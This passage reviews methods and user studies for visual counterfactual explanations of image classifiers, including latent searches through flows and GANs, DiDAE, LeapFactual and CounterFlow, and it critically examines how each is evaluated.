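Later studies of visual counterfactuals used separate generative models instead of invertible networks. The clearest success is *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which explained a classifier that decides from a street scene whether a car can turn right. The researchers had trained the classifier with a flaw that let cars on the left of the road also influence its decision.

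Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning took part in two groups of 20. Both groups studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and one group also saw a counterfactual for each image. They then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so a person who answered by judging the road correctly would match its decisions only half the time.

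The group that had seen counterfactuals predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the other group (P = 0.0028). Of the 20 people who had seen counterfactuals, 13 mentioned the left side in their written answers, and nobody in the other group did. *OCTET* measured this by looking for the word "left", which is crude, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

This result is compatible with the near-tie with the animals, because the two control groups had different amounts of information. With street scenes, the volunteers without counterfactuals saw 16 images, half as many as the other group, each with a yes-or-no decision. The control group for the animals saw 50 images sorted by score, as many as the counterfactual grid contained. Counterfactuals may therefore be far better than a handful of labelled examples, but not much better than a large, well-organised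 collection of them. Testing this on street scenes would require a third group that saw 32 images sorted by score.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) obtained a less favourable result in *Relevant Irrelevance*. Their 131 participants predicted whether a classifier would label each of eight pictures as an ankle boot or a sneaker. The classifier mislabelled half of the pictures. People who saw a counterfactual for each picture did not predict the labels significantly better than people who saw no explanation (P = 0.258).

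Another group saw what Mertes and colleagues call alterfactuals, images altered as much as possible without changing their distance from the decision boundary. A boot, for instance, might change colour and get a wider shaft while the classifier still labels it a boot. This group did better than the group without explanations (P = 0.002), as did people who saw both kinds of image (P < 0.001). People who saw only alterfactuals also did better than those who saw only counterfactuals (P = 0.042), but this difference would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons between the four groups.

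The four groups were about equally good at identifying which features mattered to the classifier. Even people who saw no explanations did well, probably because everyone knows how boots differ from sneakers. The correct answers were also less certain than for the animals, since Mertes and colleagues had to infer them partly from other explanation methods.

Alterfactuals closely resemble isofactuals, which are images that an invertible classifier can produce with exactly the original logit. Such images might have helped participants judge the background in the animal study. A second grid could have shown animals whose backgrounds changed from red to blue while the score stayed the same, which would have given participants who noticed the faint change in the first grid a reason to discount it. Sixt and colleagues did not test such a grid on people.

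Earlier evidence was similarly divided. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews user tests on images, one of which had only 26 participants, and finds mixed support for counterfactuals. Outside image classification, *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes caused by a simulated driving system and found that counterfactuals did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

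Counterfactual images can also teach people about the classes themselves. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech et al., 2025) uses them to train people to distinguish very similar categories, and reports better results than with traditional teaching materials. Images used for teaching should show how the categories really differ, whereas images used to expose a biased classifier have to show the features it wrongly uses to tell them apart.

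In many other user studies, people judge the pictures, not the classifier. In *DiG-IN* (2023), 30 volunteers compared counterfactuals from two methods side by side. In one of the two studies in *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), people judged the quality of the edits and whether they changed one thing at a time. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) reports that people preferred its more meaningful and subtle edits. Such preferences are a poor guide to how well people understand the classifier. In the study by Mertes and colleagues, participants rated counterfactuals 3.54 out of 5 and alterfactuals 3.65, practically the same, although only the alterfactuals had clearly helped them predict the classifier's output.

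## Explaining a different classifier

A step along the weight vector explains only the invertible network. Most people who need an explanation already have a classifier, which they probably chose for its accuracy, and it isn't invertible. They could train an invertible network on the same images, but its counterfactuals would explain the new network, which may rely on different features even if the two networks agree on nearly every image.

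Explaining the existing classifier requires a second model to generate the images, so the explanation depends on both models. A latent step through a linear flow also changes attributes that correlate with the classifier's logit in the flow's training data, even if the classifier ignores them. Two flows trained on images with different correlations therefore give different explanations of the same classifier, and one may wrongly suggest that the classifier uses an attribute it ignores.

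### Fitting an invertible network to existing features

*Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) attaches an invertible network to a trained classifier. The classifier's hidden features h don't determine the image, because earlier layers have discarded information. Given h, the invertible network converts an autoencoder's code for the image into a vector v, which represents the missing information and follows the same Gaussian distribution whatever h is. Running the network backwards turns a pair (h, v) into a code, which the autoencoder decodes into an image.

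Keeping h and drawing new vectors v produces images for which the classifier gives nearly the same output, much like isofactuals. One can also change h and keep v. If a linear classifier takes h as input, adding αw to h raises the logit by α‖w‖², as before. This increase holds for the altered features but may not hold exactly for the decoded image, whose features may differ slightly because the autoencoder is not exactly invertible.

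The altered features may also be impossible. After a ReLU, for example, no feature is negative, but a step of α = 0.5 from h = (0.3, 0) along w = (−1, 2) gives (−0.2, 1), which no image can produce. An invertible classifier avoids this problem because every latent vector corresponds to an image.

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) uses an invertible network to translate the original model's hidden features into separate groups of numbers for different concepts. The network learns a concept from pairs of images that share it. A person can edit one group and translate the result back into hidden features. The original model does not need to be retrained.

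### Following the gradient through a flow

Another approach uses only the classifier's output, not its hidden features. *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021) proposed searching the latent space of a separately trained flow. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. A diffeomorphism, such as a flow, is a smooth map with a smooth inverse.

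Let f_t(x) be the probability that the fixed classifier gives to the target class t. Starting from z = φ(x), the search repeats

z ← z + η ∇_z f_t(φ⁻¹(z))

where η is a small step size. After each update, the flow generates an image and the classifier evaluates it. The search stops when f_t exceeds a chosen probability, or gives up after a fixed number of updates. It works for any classifier with a gradient, and also for networks that predict a number instead of a class.

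If the classifier were linear in z, the gradient would point along w everywhere, and the search would follow the straight line z + αw. For other classifiers, the gradient changes direction during the search, so no formula gives the endpoint in advance.

To see how this differs from following the pixel gradient, let J be the Jacobian of φ⁻¹. For a small step, the image changes by

η JJᵀ ∇_x f_t

whereas ordinary gradient ascent changes it by η ∇_x f_t. The matrix JJᵀ is the only difference. Suppose that real images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and that the flow is φ⁻¹(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂). If the pixel gradient is (1, 10), ordinary ascent moves mainly in the second direction, where real images hardly vary. The latent step changes the image in the direction (1, 0.001), almost entirely along the data.

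### When the search stays near real images

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that real images lie within a thin layer, of thickness δ, around a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. They also assume that the flow fits the data well, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data distribution and the flow's distribution is less than some ε between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface vanishes after multiplication by JJᵀ as δ approaches zero.

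In the proof, a flow that fits well must place more than 1 − ε of its probability inside the thin layer of real images. In latent space, the layer must therefore contain at least that share of the Gaussian. With ε = 0.1, the share is 90%, which requires a slab at least 3.29 thick. If the layer is 0.01 thick, φ has to stretch it about 329 times. The inverse shrinks by the same factor, and JJᵀ applies the shrinkage twice, which divides the perpendicular part of the gradient by about 108,000.

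However, the assumption about the fit is very demanding. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so a flow whose density estimate was only 0.0012 bits per value worse than perfect would have a divergence of 10. The same argument would then guarantee only that the layer covers 0.0045% of the Gaussian. A slab 0.0001 thick can cover that much, so a layer 0.01 thick would not need stretching. A real flow may still stretch it, but the theorem does not guarantee this for any particular thickness.

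The theorem covers plain gradient steps, but the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each latent coordinate. Adam's first step moves all coordinates by about the same amount, however small their gradients. In the example above, this would change the image in the direction (1, 0.01), which is still mostly along the data.

Autoencoders and GANs are not exactly invertible, so they need stronger assumptions. Dombrowski and colleagues assume that the generator can produce all the data and also images slightly outside the layer. A latent path of fixed length then crosses the layer, but the matching path of images inside the layer is at most about δ long, so the generator must shrink distances in that direction more as δ decreases.

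They tested the flow version on points along a helix in three dimensions, with the upper and lower halves as the two classes. They ran 1,000 successful searches of each kind and measured how far the results were from the helix. The median distance was 2.34 for ordinary gradient ascent and 0.01 for ascent in latent space.

### Results on faces, X-rays and crowds

Dombrowski and colleagues then explained three ordinary convolutional classifiers. One recognised MNIST digits with 99% accuracy, one detected blond hair in the CelebA face photographs with 94%, and one detected an enlarged heart in chest X-rays with 86%. They set the target probability at 99%.

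When a 4 became a 9, the gap at the top closed while the stroke width and slant stayed the same. In the faces, the main change was in the hair. In the X-rays, the central region became brighter, which made the heart look larger. Ordinary gradient ascent reached the same probabilities by adding noise.

They checked the results with support vector machines, much simpler classifiers trained for the same tasks. The latent-space counterfactuals changed these classifiers' predictions far more often than the noisy images did. For the X-rays, though, the support vector machine was right only 70% of the time, so its agreement is weak evidence that a heart looks enlarged.

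A fourth network counted pedestrians in video frames from a shopping mall. The latent search raised the count by adding people at the edge of the picture or around dark areas, and lowered it by replacing people with floor tiles. A separately trained counting network responded to these changes in much the same way. With ordinary gradient ascent, the first network counted people who were not there and missed people who were, but the second network did not make these errors.

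These tests show that the images change in meaningful ways, but they don't separate what the classifier uses from what the flow adds. Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate the value of counterfactuals with a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier trained on it might use size instead of shape, and they say its counterfactuals would reveal this by showing larger squares and smaller circles. But the dataset contains no large squares. If the flow keeps the search near the data, a small square can only turn into a large circle, whether the classifier uses size or shape. Showing a large square requires a generator that can leave the training data.

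They also compared three other search methods using the same flow and face classifier, with a target probability of 50%. Zhao and colleagues' search, which tries random changes to the latent vector, succeeded for 438 of 500 faces and typically took 15 minutes. Van Looveren and Klaise's method needed about six minutes per image just to find typical faces of the target class. Joshi and colleagues use gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the image. A larger penalty kept the images closer to the originals, but the second classifier agreed less often. The plain gradient search was faster than all three.

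### Larger images from other generators

Flows need a lot of memory for large images because every layer has as many values as the image. For faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore searched the codes of StyleGAN, a pretrained GAN. They first had to find a code that approximately reproduced the photograph. With an earlier GAN, this step failed to reproduce one person's arm properly and altered some backgrounds. The search starts from this approximate copy, whose score may already differ from the original's.

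Each generated face was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels so that the same classifier could be used as before. The classifier received one pixel for each 16 by 16 block of the generated image, so only the generator determined the detail inside a block. Sharper counterfactuals can therefore look more convincing without containing any more information about the classifier.

Zeid and Bender's method, SCE-LITE-HQ, searches the codes of Stable Diffusion 3, a general image generator, and of PathLDM, a generator for microscope images of tissue. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image, computes a gradient and adjusts the code. A mask restores the original code wherever the image has changed little. To find a different counterfactual, the method uses another mask to block changes in the regions that the first counterfactual changed.

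The gradient comes from a surrogate, a second classifier trained to imitate the first while responding more smoothly to small changes. Its training includes adversarial images. In the test on blond hair, 72% of the counterfactuals counted as genuine flips with the surrogate's gradient, compared with 28% with the original classifier's. But the test favours methods that follow such a surrogate, because a flip counted only if a smoothed classifier, trained in much the same way as the surrogate, also changed its prediction.

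A smoother surrogate may also hide part of the explanation. If the original classifier relies on a fine texture and adversarial training trains the surrogate to ignore it, the search is unlikely to change that texture. The result would then describe the more robust surrogate instead of the classifier in use.

The method can still help find a classifier's errors. In one experiment, all malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another, so the classifier could recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Retraining with SCE-LITE-HQ's counterfactuals removed 47.9% of the classifier's errors, compared with 22.2% for SCE. On faces, where blond hair was closely linked with sex, SCE-LITE-HQ removed 21.6% and SCE removed 15.0%.

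One large counterfactual changed eye colour along with hair colour. Zeid and Bender take this as evidence that the method had found a misleading feature, because blue eyes and blond hair often occur together. But Stable Diffusion may also have learned that association from its own training images. Changing only the eyes and checking the classifier's score would help show whether the classifier uses eye colour.

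### Linear steps through another model's features

Giving the generator features that a linear classifier can use also makes the linear step possible again. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad et al., 2024) does this for spinal fractures and diabetic eye disease. It trains a linear classifier on a diffusion autoencoder's features and steps along the classifier's weights. Like the invertible method, this explains a classifier built on the generator's own features.

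Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, explain a separate classifier. They search the features of a diffusion autoencoder for a single direction that changes the classifier's decisions across a whole dataset. They need only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. However, a shared direction cannot adapt to an individual image, as a gradient computed for that image can.

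DiDAE trains a linear classifier, wᵀz, to imitate the outside classifier being explained. In the version described in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, converts the image into the features z. Running a diffusion model backwards gives a second code, which preserves details such as the background.

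To reverse the imitation's score, DiDAE moves z along a chosen direction v_k, for example one associated with hair colour:

z′ = z − (2wᵀz / wᵀv_k) v_k

Multiplying by wᵀ gives wᵀz′ = −wᵀz. If v_k is parallel to w, the formula gives the reflection in the boundary that Chowdhury and colleagues used. In other directions, the step must be longer. For example, if w = (1, 2) and z = (2, 1), the score is 4. Reflecting along w then takes a step of length 3.6, moving along (0, 1) takes a step of length 4, and moving along (1, 0) takes a step of length 8. If v_k is nearly perpendicular to w, the step can become so long that the diffusion model no longer produces a sensible image.

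The reversal is exact when the imitation is applied to the vector z′, but the original classifier may disagree with the imitation, and the decoded image may not have the features z′. One experiment avoided the first problem by explaining a linear classifier that took the pretrained network's features as input. Even then, only 49% of the counterfactuals changed the predictions of both this classifier and a second one. The decoding and any disagreement between the two classifiers must account for the other 51%.

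For an ordinary convolutional classifier of blond hair, 42% of DiDAE's counterfactuals passed this test, compared with 92% for SCE. This difference is large, though Bender and Morik say that SCE did slightly better overall. DiDAE was faster, producing about 12 counterfactuals a second on faces, whereas SCE needed about 50 seconds for one.

### Changing the label with flow matching

The latest methods learn how to move from one class to another and need no gradient search for each image. They use flow matching, a way of training continuous normalising flows. Take a random Gaussian vector z₀ and a vector z₁ from the data, and choose a time t between 0 and 1. The network v receives the intermediate vector

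z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁

and learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀. Many pairs pass through the same point, so it learns their average velocity. Following the velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 turns Gaussian vectors into data, and following them in reverse does the opposite.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the codes of a pretrained generator. Its velocity network receives the label c predicted by the classifier being explained. Starting from an image's code, the method moves back towards the Gaussian with c set to the current label, then forward with c set to the target label.

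If the codes of each class followed a Gaussian with variance 1 around a separate mean, this would subtract the old mean and add the new one, as ECINN's full shift does. In general, moving back should remove information about the class and keep the rest, such as handwriting style. The training loss determines the average velocities, so latent space can't be rotated freely as it can in an ordinary flow. But the same handwriting style in two classes isn't guaranteed to lead to the same Gaussian vector.

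LeapFactual replaces the class in a series of small leaps rather than all at once. After each leap, it decodes the image and labels it with the classifier. An option called injection adds more of the target class even after the label has changed. Cao and colleagues tested the method with and without injection on handwritten digits and measured how much each version changed the digits' shapes.

| Method | Target label reached | Change in area | Change in stroke thickness |
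|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 82.8% | 24.8% | 17.2% |
| Class-conditional generator | 94.2% | 25.6% | 8.6% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| LeapFactual with injection | 99.1% | 23.0% | 9.0% |

They say injection improves the labels without reducing similarity, but injection increased all six of their measures of shape change, including the two in the table.

Injection had a clearer benefit when Cao and colleagues used the images for training. A galaxy classifier trained on a fifth of the available photographs was right 81.1% of the time. Adding a counterfactual for every other class to each photograph lowered this to 79.7%, but adding counterfactuals with injection raised it to 82.4%. They explain that the ordinary counterfactuals stop at the weak classifier's boundary, which may be in the wrong place. That makes them poor training images, but an explanation of the classifier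 should stop at that boundary, because images pushed further show more about real galaxies and less about what the classifier required.

LeapFactual needs only labels, so it could explain a human judge's decisions. To test this, Cao and colleagues used CLIP in place of a person judging whether a face is smiling. They used 1,024-by-1,024-pixel faces generated by a GAN, so they didn't need to find codes for real photographs. Within five leaps, 70.6% of the images reached the target label, and within 20, 99.3% did. Asking a person up to 20 times per picture would be possible but slow. Explaining a new judge or classifier would also require retraining the velocity network, but not the generator.

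### When a flow learns the whole change in advance

In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) train a velocity network to transform one image directly into another, given the original and target labels, without using the Gaussian or the compressed codes. For training, they sort images by the classifier's predictions and pair each image with a similar one from the target class, using a pretrained autoencoder to measure similarity. Besides the flow-matching loss, they use a classification loss that rewards the network for moving towards an image with the target label. The classification loss requires the classifier's gradient during training, but making a counterfactual does not.

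On CIFAR-10, all of CounterFlow's counterfactuals reached the target label. Only 16% of those from the diffusion method FastDiME did, and FastDiME needed about 900 times as much computation per image. Sevellec and colleagues also trained CounterFlow with its two losses removed one at a time. FID here compares the generated images with real images of the target class.

| Training | Target label reached | FID |
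|---|---|---|
| Flow matching only | 68.9% | 67.64 |
| Both losses | 100.0% | 62.54 |
| Classification loss only | 48.9% | 444.88 |

More than two thirds of the images reached the target without any gradient from the classifier. Learning how one class differs from another was therefore enough in most cases. The classification loss may have made the remaining changes clearer, or it may have taught the network to add adversarial patterns. Checking the images with an independently trained classifier would help distinguish these possibilities, but the evaluation used only the classifier being explained.

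Sevellec and colleagues deliberately gave the classifier badly scaled inputs, which reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%, and retrained CounterFlow. All images still reached the target, and FID rose only to 64.03. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on an accurate classifier. But if the worse classifier used different features, its counterfactuals should have looked different, and we can't tell from similar FID scores whether they did.

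With a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations, only 83.5% of the images reached the target, but their FID improved to 55.72. This fits the suspicion that some changes made for the ordinary classifier were adversarial, although the robust classifier may also require larger changes for other reasons.

In most of the displayed examples, the label changed early on the path. The rest of the path made the image look more like a typical member of the target class. The first image with the new label would often explain the decision better than the final image.

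### One network or two

The methods differ in which classifier guides the change and how much work each counterfactual takes.

| Method | Classifier that guides the change | Work for each counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Step along w | The invertible network itself | One pass in each direction |
| Latent gradient search | Any classifier with a gradient | A gradient through both models at every step |
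| DiDAE | A linear imitation | One diffusion run in each direction |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | A smoothed imitation | A gradient at every denoising step |
| LeapFactual | Any source of labels | One decoding and one new label per leap |
| CounterFlow | Any classifier with a gradient during training | 40 passes through the velocity network |

Only the invertible classifier reaches a chosen score by formula. A gradient search can also get very close, because it measures the score of the actual image and can take smaller steps near the end. LeapFactual and CounterFlow aim for a label instead of a particular probability. DiDAE sets the imitation's score exactly, but the real classifier's score may be quite different.

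Separate generators also allow much larger images. ECINN's later tests used faces of 64 by 64 pixels, while StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion produced counterfactuals of 1,024 by 1,024. CounterFlow works directly on pixels and has so far handled only images of 32 by 32. Sevellec and colleagues did not try ImageNet because training would have exceeded their computing budget, and with ImageNet's thousand classes, the model would have had to learn 999,000 pairs of original and target labels.

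The main advantage of a single network is still that the classifier and decoder match exactly, so it needs neither an approximate code for the original image nor an imitation of the classifier. But few classifiers in use are invertible, and replacing one with an invertible network would often reduce accuracy.

If the flow and the classifier are separate models, either can be changed while the other stays fixed. For example, if the same flow were used to explain a lipstick classifier and a makeup classifier, any difference between their counterfactuals for the same face would come from the classifiers. In the ECINN experiments, each classifier had its own flow, so the similar heatmaps for lipstick and makeup could have come from the classifiers or the flows.

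One could also explain the lipstick classifier with two generators, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs in which lipstick and eye makeup occur independently. If the eyes darken only with the first generator, the change probably comes from its training data. This test isn't possible with an invertible classifier, because retraining the generator also changes the classifier.
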